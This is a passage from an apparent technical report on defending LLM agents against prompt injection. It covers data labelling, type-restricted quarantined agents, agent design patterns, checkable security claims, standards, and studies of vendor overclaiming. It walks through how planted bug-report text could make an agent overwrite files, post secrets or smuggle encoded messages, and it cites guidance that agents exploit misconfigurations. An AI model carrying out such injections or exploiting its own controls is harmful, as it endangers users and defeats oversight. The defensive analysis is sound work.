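The most serious of the four limitations listed in Microsoft's May post is that developers have to label each data source themselves. According to the post, the software treats any unlabeled tool as trusted and public. If a developer forgot to label `read_issue`, a stranger's report would count as trusted, and `write_file` would run on the stranger's instructions.

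The undated documentation gives a safer default, which treats output from an unlabelled tool as untrusted and public, but another passage describes such output as inheriting the label of the tool's inputs. Developers need to check how their own version behaves, but neither default protects a secret. If they forgot to label `read_file` as private, the contents of `.env` would be wrongly labelled public, and a correctly working policy check would allow the comment at step 4.

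A label can also mark data as more trustworthy than it is. Microsoft worked with GitHub, the code-hosting service, to add labels to the software that connects agents to GitHub. The software labels material from public repositories as untrusted and public, and material from private repositories as trusted and private. If an employee pastes a customer's complaint into a private repository, any instruction hidden in the complaint is labeled as trusted.

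Microsoft's other limitations mostly concern how much useful work the agent can do:

- Once untrusted text enters the context, the rest of the run stays untrusted unless the developers explicitly remove the text.
- Approval requests do not show the user the full set of labels behind a refusal.
- The quarantined model answers a single question and cannot hold a longer exchange.

### Passing on only numbers and choices

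*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) develops the idea of restricted answers, which Costa and colleagues proposed but left out of their experiments. A quarantined agent reads the untrusted text and may return only integers, decimal numbers, yes-or-no answers and choices from a list the developers wrote, so the privileged agent, which takes the actions, never receives free text from an outsider.

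Their design for a bug-fixing agent has four stages:

1. The quarantined agent reads the bug report and explores the code. It returns the type of bug, the likely size of the fix, and a list of suspicious places in the code, each given as a file number, a role and a range of lines.
2. A planning agent, which has not seen the report, uses this information to write three repair plans.
3. A judge model that has seen the report compares the plans and returns only the number of the best one.
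4. The privileged agent carries out that plan on a clean copy of the code.

The researchers compared this agent with an undefended one on 180 real bug reports, and ran similar comparisons for a shopping agent and a calendar agent:

| Agent | Model | Tasks completed, undefended | Tasks completed, defended | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | GPT-4o | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0.0% |
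| Calendar | GPT-4o | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0.0% |
| Bug fixing | GPT-5.2 | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0.0% |

How much the permitted types limit an agent depends on how much of the useful information fits into them. A meeting time fits easily into a list of time slots. For the shopping agent, the quarantined agent scores each customer review from 0 to 10 for relevance and for how strongly it supports the product, and the privileged agent sees the median scores and the number of reviews. A bug report often explains why the code is wrong, which a list of line numbers cannot convey.

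Jacob and colleagues' design for a bug-fixing agent guarantees that the privileged agent will not read the attacker's words. They describe the final patch as "guaranteed to be safe", but the attacker can still influence the numbers and choices the privileged agent receives. A false bug report could direct the agent to the lines that check users' passwords and classify them as faulty logic, and the agent might then weaken the check. The researchers acknowledge that their method does not prevent this kind of deception, which they treat as separate from prompt injection.

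The types also need limits. A score from 0 to 10 has eleven possible values and carries at most about 3.5 bits, but an integer of unlimited length can encode any text. Jacob and colleagues limit the length of lists so that attackers can't smuggle in encoded messages. A reviewer should also check that every integer has a limited range.

### The 2025 design patterns

In June 2025, researchers from IBM, ETH Zurich, Google, Microsoft and other organisations published six design patterns for agents. Willison (2025) summarises them in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* and welcomes their realism. The patterns share the principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger a consequential action. This means the agent can no longer carry out arbitrary tasks. Some of the drawbacks in the last column follow from the designs and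 are not in Willison's summary.

| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker can still affect | What the agent gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | The model chooses actions but never sees their results | Nothing, through tool results | Any task that requires reading a result |
| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its tool calls before reading untrusted data | The content passed between calls, such as the body of an email | Tasks in which the next step depends on what the agent finds |
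| Map-reduce | A separate sub-agent reads each document and returns a restricted answer | The answer about the attacker's own document | Tasks that require reading several documents together |
| Dual LLM | A quarantined model reads the text and stores its output in variables | The contents of those variables | Tasks in which the planning model must understand the text |
| Code-then-execute | The privileged model writes a program that specifies the calls and data flows | The values that pass through the program | Steps that the program did not provide for |
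| Context-minimisation | The software removes the user's prompt before a later step | The step that used the prompt, such as a database query | Later steps that depend on the user's exact wording |

CaMeL uses the code-then-execute pattern. Jacob and colleagues describe CaMeL as extending the Dual LLM pattern with capabilities and security policies. Context-minimisation defends against a different attacker, the user. In Willison's example, a customer asks a sales chatbot for a car quote and tries to talk it into a large discount. The software turns the request into a database query and deletes the customer's words before the model writes its answer.

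Plan-then-execute works well when a user wants today's schedule sent to a manager. A malicious calendar entry can corrupt the body of the email but cannot change the recipient. The pattern works poorly for the maintenance agent, because the agent has to read the bug report to find out which files to open.

For software agents that need outside documentation, the paper proposes that a quarantined model convert it into a strictly formatted description, with method names of at most 30 characters. Willison doubts that this is strict enough. An attacker could name a method `run_rm_dash_rf_for_compliance`, which is 29 characters long and suggests a command that deletes files.

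## Writing claims that a security reviewer can check

The maintainers of the software project want their agent to work through public bug reports overnight, unattended. A security reviewer deciding whether to allow this needs to know what could happen, what prevents it, how anyone knows the prevention works, and who accepts the remaining risk. If the developers answer only that "our fine-tuned model is immune to prompt injection", they name a type of attack but no harm, and they give the reviewer nothing to inspect.

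### Microsoft's rule for what counts as a vulnerability

Microsoft's security response centre rates reported flaws against a table known as a bug bar. *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* (2023) announced an extension of that table to AI products. In the current version, Microsoft rates the severity of a prompt injection by its security impact. An injection is critical if it lets an attacker steal another user's data, or perform privileged actions on that user's behalf, without the user doing anything. It is important if the user has to click something first. Extracting a product's system prompt does not count as a vulnerability.

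Suppose a stranger's instructions in one bug report make the agent write its comment in rhyme, and those in another make it post a password. A test that counts successful injections would score the two equally, but under Microsoft's rule only the second is a vulnerability. The reviewer doesn't need a promise that no injection will ever work, and nobody knows how to keep one. A promise that no password can leave the system is more useful and easier to keep.

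Microsoft uses the rule to decide which reports to treat as security flaws and how urgently, so another organisation cannot adopt it as a list of harms. The job candidate whose CV makes a model write a flattering summary has only influenced the output, which is not always a vulnerability under Microsoft's rule. But an employer who relies on those summaries could hire the wrong person. Each team has to decide which harms matter to it before it writes any claims.

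### The parts of a checkable claim

A claim that a reviewer can check has seven parts:

| Part | What it states | Example for the maintenance agent |
|---|---|---|
| Property | An event that must not happen, described so that anyone could recognise it | A file outside `/repo/docs` changes |
| Scope | The release, tools and settings that the claim covers | Release 3.2 with its four tools |
| Threat model | Who the attacker is, what they know and what they can do | A stranger who knows the design and can file any number of bug reports |
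| Assumptions | Facts about the system that the claim depends on | Every write passes through the monitor |
| Evidence | What the reviewer can inspect or repeat | The code that checks paths, and the running configuration |
| Residual risk | The harm that remains possible, and who accepts it | False statements in the documentation, accepted by the lead maintainer |
| Voiding changes | Changes after which the claim lapses until someone checks it again | A new tool |

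A true statement can mislead if it leaves out the scope. Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attacks in one coding environment, but attackers usually got through within 200 attempts when the same model operated a graphical interface. A vendor could accurately quote the coding result to a customer who was buying a product that operates a graphical interface.

A security claim is unsound if the attacker in the threat model can make any of its assumptions false. For example, the claim can assume that the agent has no shell tool, because only the developers decide which tools the agent gets, but it cannot assume that bug reports contain no hidden text, because strangers write them.

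### Enforced, measured and intended claims

An enforced claim is a claim that software outside the model makes an event impossible as long as the assumptions hold. To check it, a reviewer needs the design, the code and the configuration. Even a sound design can omit a route that nobody thought of, and sound code does nothing if it is switched off in the running product. Anthropic believed that its security evaluations had no internet access when they did, and reading the design would not have revealed this.

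Testing can support an enforced claim if the tester bypasses the model, as Muruaga did, and sends forbidden calls straight to the monitor.

A measured claim states how often something happened in a test. The reviewer needs to know who attacked, what they knew about the defence, how many attempts they had, what counted as a success, who or what scored the attempts, and which model version they attacked. The raw counts should come with an upper confidence bound. The attacks should be adaptive, as CAISI concluded from its agent-hijacking experiments.

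An intended claim states what the developers trained or instructed the model to do. The evidence is a training record or a system prompt, which shows only that the developers tried to produce the behavior. Christodorescu and colleagues describe the guarantee from training a model "to never do X" as conditional and statistical, so an intended claim can't support a security decision until someone measures the result.

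The wording of a claim often doesn't show whether it is enforced, intended or measured. "The agent asks before it deletes anything" is enforced if software holds every delete call until a person approves it. It is intended if its only basis is a line in the system prompt telling the model to ask. It is measured if the developers ran 500 trials and counted how often the model asked, in which case they should give the count.

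### Rewriting "immune to prompt injection"

The agent in this example has four tools, which read bug reports, read files, write files and post comments. A reference monitor checks each call against a policy, and the developers have fine-tuned the model to resist injected instructions. They could replace their original sentence with four claims. The first concerns writing files:

> Enforced: Release 3.2 cannot change any file outside `/repo/docs`, whatever a bug report contains and whatever the model outputs.

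This holds under four assumptions:

- Every write passes through the monitor, and the agent has no shell or other tool that can change files.
- The monitor works out the real location of a file at the moment of writing, including any dots in the path and any symbolic links, which are files that point to other files.
- The agent cannot edit the monitor or its policy.
- No program with wider permissions runs files from `/repo/docs`.

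The last assumption is easy to miss. Sphinx, a widely used documentation builder, runs a Python file called `conf.py` whenever it builds the pages, and many projects keep that file in the documentation folder. An attacker who got the agent to rewrite `conf.py` could make the build server do things the agent itself cannot. The developers can prevent this by letting the agent write only plain text pages, or by building the documentation in an isolated environment.

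To check the claim, the reviewer reads the path-checking code, lists the tools in the running product, tries forbidden writes directly against the monitor and looks at how the project builds its documentation. Adding a tool, changing the monitor or changing the build process voids the claim, but replacing the model does not, because the claim already allows for the worst text a model could output.

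Refused calls can also help detect attacks. David C expects that attackers will usually have to refine an attack before it works, so a log of failed tool calls can expose one early. The developers could also state that alerts go to a named person, who then becomes part of what the reviewer checks.

The second claim concerns secrets:

> Enforced: Release 3.2 cannot publish the contents of `/repo/config`, because it cannot read that folder.

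The claim covers the project's passwords only if they are all in that folder. People copy passwords into test files and old bug reports, so this assumption is a bigger concern for the reviewer than the monitor's code. The reviewer can scan the rest of the repository for text that looks like a key, but somebody could commit a file containing a password the next day. Moving the passwords off the machine would be a stronger design. Labels that follow the data would also help, as long as someone had labelled every copy.

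No software can recognise every misleading comment, so the third claim has to be a measurement. The figures are invented for illustration:

> In a test, three people who knew the design of release 3.2 tried to make the agent recommend a software package of their choice in a public comment. They succeeded in 6 of 40 scenarios, with up to 100 attempts at each.

That is 15 per cent of the scenarios, with a 95 per cent upper bound of about 27 per cent. The claim depends on a fair sample of scenarios, correct scoring, the same model and system prompt as in the test, and attackers no more skilled or persistent than the testers. Any change to the model voids the result, so developers who use a hosted model need to fix its version or repeat the test after each update.

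The fourth claim is all that remains of the original sentence:

> Intended: We fine-tuned the model to ignore instructions in bug reports.

It needs no assumptions because it is not a guarantee about attacks. The developers should still include it so that the reviewer knows the model may also ignore legitimate instructions, such as the steps that reproduce a fault.

None of the four claims contains the word "immune" or any substitute for it. David C advises buyers to beware of products that claim to "stop" prompt injection and to look instead for suppliers who understand how their products reduce it.

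### Which claim would justify approval

The worst thing the agent could do with its write tool is change the release script, because everyone who installs the project would then get the altered software. Suppose the maintainers cannot tolerate this happening even once. If the assumptions behind the enforced claim about writing files hold, that claim alone is enough to justify approving the write tool with respect to this harm. It would be enough even if the model obeyed every injection it read, which fits Microsoft's advice to design systems expecting that some attacks will succeed.

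The training claim could not justify approval because it includes no result. A measured claim about the release script could not justify it either, because even if the testers had failed in all 40 scenarios, the upper bound on their success rate would still be about 7 per cent.

A reviewer can approve the write tool without approving the whole agent. Strangers can get a misleading comment posted in perhaps a quarter of scenarios, so the reviewer might require the agent to save its comments as drafts for a maintainer to post. The write claim also permits any change inside `/repo/docs`, including installation instructions that tell readers to download malware. The maintainers could keep the agent's changes on a separate, unpublished branch until someone has read them. Whoever accepts the remaining risk should be told that a tired maintainer might let through a false page or a bad link.

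David C advises that if no arrangement reduces the remaining risk to a level the owner can accept, the system may not be a good use for a language model. A reviewer can apply this test by listing everything an attacker could do with direct control of the agent's tools, removing whatever the enforced claims rule out, and asking the risk owner about each remaining harm. If the owner could accept a harm occasionally, measured claims help estimate how often it might happen. They aren't enough for a harm that must never happen, because no test can establish that an attack's success rate is zero.

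Suppose the maintainers wanted the agent to repair the release script overnight, based on strangers' reports. They would have to drop the write claim, because the agent would need the permission that the claim rules out. The reviewer should then refuse, and the maintainers could instead have the agent propose repairs for a person to apply. Some jobs may not need a model. For example, an ordinary program can sort bug reports by version number and operating system if the form has fields for them.

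### Assurance cases

Large systems need many claims, and someone has to show that together they support the conclusion. Engineers who build aircraft, railways and nuclear plants do this with an assurance case, often called a safety case when the conclusion is about safety. It has a main claim, an argument that divides it into smaller claims, and evidence for each smaller claim.

For the maintenance agent, the main claim might be that a stranger cannot use the agent to alter the released software. The argument is that the agent could alter it only by writing a file, running a command or using a credential, and a smaller claim covers each route. The evidence for the claim about files is the policy and the path check. For commands it is the list of tools, and for credentials it is the account's permissions.

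A good case also records the doubts that could defeat it. John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein's *Eliminative Argumentation* (2015) sorts these doubts into three kinds. A rebutting doubt is a reason to think a claim is false, such as a bug report that did change the release. An undermining doubt is a reason to distrust the evidence, such as a test that used an older version of the monitor. An undercutting doubt is a reason to think the conclusion might not follow even if the evidence is sound. The `conf.py` file raises an undercutting doubt, because a stranger could still alter the release through the build server even if every claim in the case about the agent's own writes were true. On this approach, removing reasons for doubt increases confidence in the main claim, and further favourable evidence does little if an undercutting doubt remains.

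The known weakness of assurance cases is that the people who write them usually want a particular answer. Nancy Leveson's *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) warns that people asked to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it is not. In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod with a recently completed safety case caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the people preparing the safety case had assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" after some thirty years of flying, and had missed design flaws that the exercise should have caught.

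Leveson's remedy is to try to show that the system is unsafe rather than safe. A security team can do this by asking someone who gains nothing from the launch to list the doubts, and by leaving the unresolved ones in the document. The reviewer should be suspicious of a case with no open doubts, since nobody may have looked for any. The format is still useful, because writing "the agent could do this only by" forces the writers to commit to a complete list of routes, which gives a critic something definite to attack.

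### ETSI's baseline standard

The European standards body ETSI published a technical specification on AI security, TS 104 223, in April 2025. In December 2025 it published the successor, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223), as a full European Standard, which national standards bodies had to adopt by 30 September 2026. ETSI's drafting rules use "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations.

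Some of the requirements concern outcomes. Developers and the organisations that run AI systems shall ensure that their systems withstand adversarial attacks, unexpected inputs and failures. They shall also assess the risk before giving an AI system permissions on other systems, and grant only those it needs to function. A team can easily turn the permissions requirement into an enforced claim that a reviewer can check against the configuration. For the requirement to withstand adversarial attacks, the team first has to define an attacker and a threshold, because the requirement specifies neither and nobody can say whether the system complies without them.

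The standard also sets requirements for evidence. Developers shall keep an audit trail of models, datasets and prompts, and shall have every system tested as part of a security assessment before release. The organisations that run the systems shall test them again before deployment. The standard only recommends using independent testers and sharing the test findings with the organisation that will run the system. It also only recommends that developers treat a major update as a new version and repeat the security tests. This "should" is weak, because a major update is the event most likely to invalidate a measured claim, though the standard does require both groups to re-run evaluations on released models that they intend to use.

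ETSI is stricter about residual risk. Its standard requires developers who identify a threat they cannot resolve to tell the organisations running the system, which must then tell their users. The standard also states that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems despite the controls. A supplier who calls a model immune does not give customers the information that the disclosure requirement is meant to provide.

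A companion specification, TS 104 216, gives guidance on assessing whether a system conforms. Another ETSI specification, TS 104 008, describes how to collect evidence continuously for systems that keep changing, so that an assessment does not rest on a single inspection.

### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU AI Act applies to high-risk systems, a legal category that includes software for screening job applicants but probably not an agent that maintains a project's documentation. High-risk systems must have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. They must also be resilient to outsiders who try to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting their vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, this includes measures against manipulated training data and inputs designed to make the model err.

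Article 15 requires outcomes, but the word "appropriate" does not specify their level. The only evidence the article requires is a statement of accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. Most of the other evidence requirements are elsewhere in the Act. Article 11 and its annex require technical documentation that includes signed and dated test reports and a description of the cybersecurity measures. Article 13 requires the instructions to state the level of robustness and cybersecurity that the provider has tested and that users can expect. Under Article 9, the provider must judge the residual risk acceptable.

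These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules.

Harmonised standards are supposed to supply the missing detail. If a provider follows one, the authorities presume that its system meets the requirements the standard covers (a "presumption of conformity"). A standard has this effect only after the European Commission has cited it for this purpose, so conforming to EN 304 223 does not automatically satisfy Article 15. Galisai's white paper on AI Act standards (2026) proposes that general standards define the process and the structure of the evidence, while sector profiles set thresholds and acceptance criteria.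 Under this proposal, a recruitment tool and a medical device would document their attack tests in the same way but might have to reach different results. AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, offers providers a legally non-binding guide to conformity assessment.

### NIST and OWASP guidance on agents

NIST has not yet finished its security controls for agents. Its catalogue SP 800-53 lists controls that organisations can select and assess. An overlay adapts the catalogue to a particular kind of system, as NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* explains. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, updated on 20 October 2026, lists planned overlays for single agents and for groups of agents, but the only outline it offers for download is for predictive AI. The title says "super intelligence" because an executive order of September 2026 requires US federal agencies to use that term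 in place of "artificial intelligence".

NIST's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026), published on 27 October, sets out ten principles. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, they call for each agent to have its own identity, with minimal, temporary and revocable access, and for a separation between what an agent is permitted to do and what it decides to try. Software can enforce these requirements. The tenets also cover evidence, in the form of an action record that the agent cannot alter. NIST says that "guardrails alone are insufficient", but acknowledges that current technology does not fully meet every tenet.

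NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) is voluntary guidance, aimed mainly at organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. It recommends least privilege, strict lists of permitted network destinations, tests of the controls by both people and AI systems before use, and instructions that tell agents the limits of their task. The guidance lists these together, but in this report's terms the first two support enforced claims, the tests support measured claims, and the instructions support only an intended claim. The agencies add that developers should expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations frequently. The assumptions behind an enforced claim therefore have to hold against the agent itself as well as against outsiders who send it messages.

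The same document shows why a reviewer should ask for definitions. It defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed, and it treats actions caused by a prompt injection as instructed by the attacker. The claim "no control incidents this year" could therefore be true of a product that attackers hijack every week. For example, an agent that posted a password because of a planted instruction could have a critical vulnerability on Microsoft's scale without adding to the count of control incidents.

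OWASP has published a list of the ten most critical risks for agentic applications. FINOS's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* ranks agent goal hijacking first and places poisoned memory and unexpected code execution lower. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* describes the framework's principle of "least agency", giving an agent only the autonomy it needs for safe, bounded tasks, and recommends using the list for threat modelling before deployment. The list helps a team write the property and the threat model in a claim, but the evidence has to come from the team's own product. One entry concerns attackers who exploit people's trust in an agent. Developers who rely on a human approver should consider this risk before they describe the approval step as enforced, because software can guarantee only that someone sees each request.

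## How overclaiming affects a reviewer's trust

An overclaim is a security claim stronger than its evidence or mechanism supports, such as "immune to prompt injection" in a vendor's documents. If a reviewer finds that the claim is false, they have to decide how far to believe everything else the vendor has written, and they may doubt claims that are true.

### Common overclaims

The most obvious way to overclaim is to present a tendency as a guarantee. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused Evolv Technologies, which makes AI-powered security scanners, of advertising that its scanners would detect all weapons. A scanner detects weapons at some rate, but saying it will detect all of them guarantees that it will never miss one.

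A vendor can also present a static test result as robustness. Nasr and colleagues broke twelve defences, most of which were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero. Those rates may have been accurate, but only for the attacks the developers tried.

A real guarantee becomes an overclaim when someone leaves out its assumptions. Certificates for image classifiers, for example, cover only changes below a stated size. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) notes that people sometimes assume certified defences can withstand adaptive attacks, and cites the Shadow Attack as a counterexample. This attack makes changes that are larger than the certificate allows but still hard to see, and the classifier then certifies the wrong label. The proof remains correct because it never covered changes that large. According to *Laundering AI Authority with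 Adversarial Examples* (2026), the certified size is typically smaller than a change people would fail to notice, so a buyer is likely to think "certified robust" covers much more than it does.

Jacob and colleagues' phrase "guaranteed to be safe" likewise promised more than the design of their bug-fixing agent can guarantee.

### The record before language models

Researchers were testing robustness claims about image classifiers long before companies sold AI agents. Attackers fool these classifiers with adversarial examples, images altered slightly so that the classifier mislabels them. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner examined ten published methods for detecting such images and found that an attacker who adapted to the method could evade all ten.

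*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. The usual attack on an image classifier calculates a gradient, which shows how a small change to each pixel would affect the classifier's error. The attack then changes the pixels in the direction that most increases the error, and repeats. Seven of the nine defences relied on making the gradient useless. Some passed the image through a cleaning step that had no usable gradient, some made random changes, and others used a chain of calculations so long that the gradient vanished or exploded. Images that fooled the classifier still existed, but the usual attack could no longer find them.

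Athalye and colleagues found other ways to search for attacks. A cleaning step returns nearly the same image it receives, so they ran it normally but calculated the gradient as if the image had not changed. When a defence made random changes, they averaged the gradient over many random draws. Six of the seven defences failed completely, with accuracy under attack between 0 and 9 per cent when each was used alone. The seventh failed partly and kept 55 per cent accuracy on images of handwritten digits.

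The two defences that held up both trained the classifier on adversarial examples. Although the stronger one was only 47 per cent accurate under attack, Athalye and colleagues concluded that their attacks did not invalidate its developers' claims, because they had not promised more.

The same paper lists warning signs that a test used a weak attack, which a reviewer can look for in a developer's results. An attacker who may change an image without limit should always succeed, since they could replace it with a different picture, so a reported success rate below 100 per cent means the attack is at fault. An attacker who can see inside the model should do at least as well as one who cannot. In the June 2026 test of Progent, the adaptive attack succeeded less often than the stock one, which is a similar sign.

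By 2020, nearly all new defences came with some kind of adaptive test. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) tested thirteen of these defences from leading conferences and circumvented them all, reducing most to the accuracy of an undefended model. They needed no new techniques. Often the developers had reused an attack designed for an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. One defence, k-Winners-Take-All, deliberately hid its gradients, although Athalye and colleagues had explained two years earlier why that doesn't work. Tramèr and colleagues contacted the developers of all thirteen defences, and all but one team, which did not reply, acknowledged that the attacks worked.

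These attacks can be quick. *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks* (2020) describes an attack on a defence published at a major security conference that year. The attack took two and a half hours from first looking at the code to the final break, which the paper describes as fairly typical. A reviewer may therefore learn more from having a skilled outsider attack a system for an afternoon than from a long table of static results.

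### What twelve failures in twelve imply

Suppose a new vendor claims that its trained defence resists adaptive attackers, and the reviewer knows only that all twelve defences in the 2025 study failed. Let q be the share of such claims that hold. A uniform prior treats every value of q from 0 to 1 as equally likely before any results are known, which gives the first claim tested an even chance of holding.

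The twelve failures make high values of q much less plausible. If q were 0.5, twelve claims in a row would all fail only once in 4,096 times. If q were 0.05, they would all fail 54 per cent of the time. Weighting each value of q by how well it predicts the failures, and then averaging, gives a short formula known as Laplace's rule of succession:

```
chance the next claim holds = (claims that held + 1) / (claims tested + 2)
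                            = (0 + 1) / (12 + 2)
                            = 1/14, or about 7%
```

Adding the earlier studies barely changes the answer:

| Study | Defences tested | Defences that held |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner, 2017 | 10 | 0 |
| Athalye and colleagues, 2018 | 9 | 2 |
| Tramèr and colleagues, 2020 | 13 | 0 |
| Nasr and colleagues, 2025 | 12 | 0 |
| Total | 44 | 2 |

With the partial break counted as a failure, the formula gives 3/46, or 6.5 per cent.

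Both figures depend on the defences being a fair sample of the claims a reviewer will meet, which they are not. If researchers had examined 100 defences and published only the twelve they broke, the other 88 could all be sound. Tramèr and colleagues partly address this by reporting every defence they initially selected, whatever the result. But they chose those defences to illustrate different ideas, and none of the four samples was random. Athalye and colleagues left out two defences with provable security claims, and Nasr and colleagues left out systems such as CaMeL.

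The choice of which defences to test could also make the record look too good. Many of the broken defences had passed peer review, and their developers had released the code or would share it on request. If no outsider has examined a vendor's claim, it may deserve less than 7 per cent confidence.

The failures were also not fully independent. Several defences shared the same flaw, and Nicholas Carlini worked on all four studies, so the record partly reflects what a few very good attackers can do. The 7 per cent is best treated as a rough starting point for judging claims that a trained model, prompt or filter resists adaptive attacks. It does not apply to claims that software outside the model blocks an action, because none of the 44 cases tested such a claim.

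The reviewer should then adjust that starting estimate using the vendor's own evidence. How much depends on how often a broken defence would pass the same test. Suppose, for illustration, that sound defences always pass. If 90 per cent of broken defences also pass a static test, a pass raises the chance that the claim holds from 7.1 per cent to only 7.9 per cent. If 10 per cent of them pass a strong adaptive test run by outsiders, a pass raises it to about 43 per cent. Many of the thirteen defences broken in 2020 had passed adaptive tests run by their own developers, so the reviewer should not assume that broken defences so rarely pass a developer's own test.

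### One false claim and the vendor's other claims

Discovering that a claim is false also tells the reviewer something about the vendor. The figures in this example are illustrative. Suppose 80 per cent of vendors are careful, and 5 per cent of their claims are false. The other 20 per cent are careless, and half of their claims are false. Out of 1,000 claims spread evenly across these vendors:

| Vendors | Claims | False | True |
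|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 800 | 40 | 760 |
| Careless | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| All | 1,000 | 140 | 860 |

Before checking anything, the reviewer should expect 14 per cent of a vendor's claims to be false. If one claim turns out to be false, the chance that the vendor is careless rises from 20 per cent to 100/140, or about 71 per cent. The expected share of false claims among the rest is then:

```
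0.71 × 50% + 0.29 × 5% = about 37%
```

For a vendor with 19 other claims, the expected number of false ones rises from fewer than 3 to about 7, even though the reviewer has learned nothing new about the mechanisms behind those claims. The agent's path check, for instance, works as well as it did before.

A claim that proves true has a smaller effect, lowering the expected share of false claims from 14 to about 10 per cent. After one false claim, the reviewer would have to verify four true ones to bring the share back below 14 per cent.

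This effect is stronger when vendors differ more in how often they make false claims. If every vendor made false claims 14 per cent of the time, one false claim would reveal nothing about a vendor's other claims. The reason a claim was false also matters. A careful vendor might publish a wrong figure because an automatic grader missed some attacks, whereas calling a system "immune" suggests that nobody checked whether the evidence could support the claim.

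When a vendor overstates its model's resistance to attack, its test reports lose more credibility than its claims about limits that the system enforces, because the reviewer usually cannot check the reports directly. If the vendor says that its agent has no shell tool, the reviewer can list the agent's tools. But if the vendor says that three skilled attackers spent a week on a test and succeeded in 6 of 40 scenarios, the reviewer usually has to trust that the attackers were skilled and that nobody left out a bad result.

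### Confidence that backfires

Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues found in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (2007) that errors damaged a witness's credibility more when the witness had been confident about them. Jarrett (2007), in *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error*, describes their two experiments. In the first, 48 students each read one of four versions of a trial transcript, in which the key witness was either certain or uncertain and either did or did not make an error about when a thief left a room. Students found the certain witness more credible when there was no error, but the uncertain witness more credible when there was one.

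In the second experiment, 103 people judged two witnesses who disagreed about a car accident. At first, the participants believed the confident witness more. After learning that each witness had made a mistake about something else they did that day, the participants believed the unconfident one more. The mistakes were unrelated to the accident, so the result resembles the spillover from one vendor claim to another.

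In related experiments, MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney found that when two witnesses opposed each other, people favoured the well-calibrated one, whose confidence matched how often they were right. Neither confidence nor accuracy alone explained whom people believed. The researchers concluded that credibility depends on whether a source had good reason for its belief. An honest vendor therefore has a motive to explain how an error happened.

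Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, tested the same idea with advice. In their first study, 184 people, mostly students, estimated strangers' weights from photographs of their heads and shoulders. A fictional adviser then offered an estimate, and the participants could revise their own. Confident advisers claimed to be 95 per cent sure on average, and unconfident ones 30 per cent. For the first five photographs, the advice was either always right or always wrong, and the participants learned the true weight after each one. At the end, they rated the adviser's credibility, with higher numbers meaning more credible:

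| Adviser | Confident | Unconfident |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 4.00 | 3.67 |
| Wrong | 2.23 | 2.84 |

Participants thought least of the adviser who was confident and wrong. They followed accurate advisers more than inaccurate ones, but an adviser's confidence made no reliable difference to how far they revised their estimates. People may therefore think less of an overconfident source and still act on its advice.

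### When nobody checks

The second study by Sah and colleagues shows why people can benefit from overclaiming. Its 377 participants did the same task, but some learned for free whether the advice was right, some never learned, and some could pay to find out. The price was one lottery ticket per photograph, and participants could earn at most two tickets for each.

With free feedback, participants again gave the lowest rating to the confident adviser who was wrong. Without feedback, they could not tell whether advice was right, so its accuracy made no difference. They rated confident advisers higher than unconfident ones, and moved their estimates 93 per cent of the way towards a confident adviser's figure and 60 per cent of the way towards an unconfident one's.

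A product review most resembles the third condition, because checking a claim takes time and money. In that condition, 53 per cent of participants with an unconfident adviser paid for feedback at least once, compared with 35 per cent of those with a confident one. Confident advisers were about twice as persuasive as unconfident ones among participants who never paid, but confidence had no effect among those who did. Because participants chose whether to pay, this difference does not show that checking removed the effect.

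An overclaim may discourage reviewers from making the check that would expose it. They can guard against this by deciding what to check based on the harm each claim is supposed to prevent, before they read how confident the vendor is. For example, if a bug report could alter the release script, the restriction on writing to that script needs checking, however confidently the vendor describes it.

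Participants in these experiments were mostly students judging photographs or transcripts. Security reviewers have training and a professional duty to check, so they may react differently. The experiments make it plausible that unwarranted confidence reduces scrutiny, but their percentages can't be applied to reviewers.

### Admitting uncertainty

A vendor might overclaim because it fears that an honest error range will look weak. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested this fear in four online experiments with 4,249 people in total. In the first, 1,122 participants read a figure for unemployment, tiger numbers or global warming. The unemployment text gave an estimate of 1,484,000 people. One version added a range from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, and another added that the number "could be somewhat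 higher or lower".

| Version | Trust in the number | Trust in the report's writers |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate only | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Estimate with a range | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Estimate with a vague statement | 3.51 | 4.19 |

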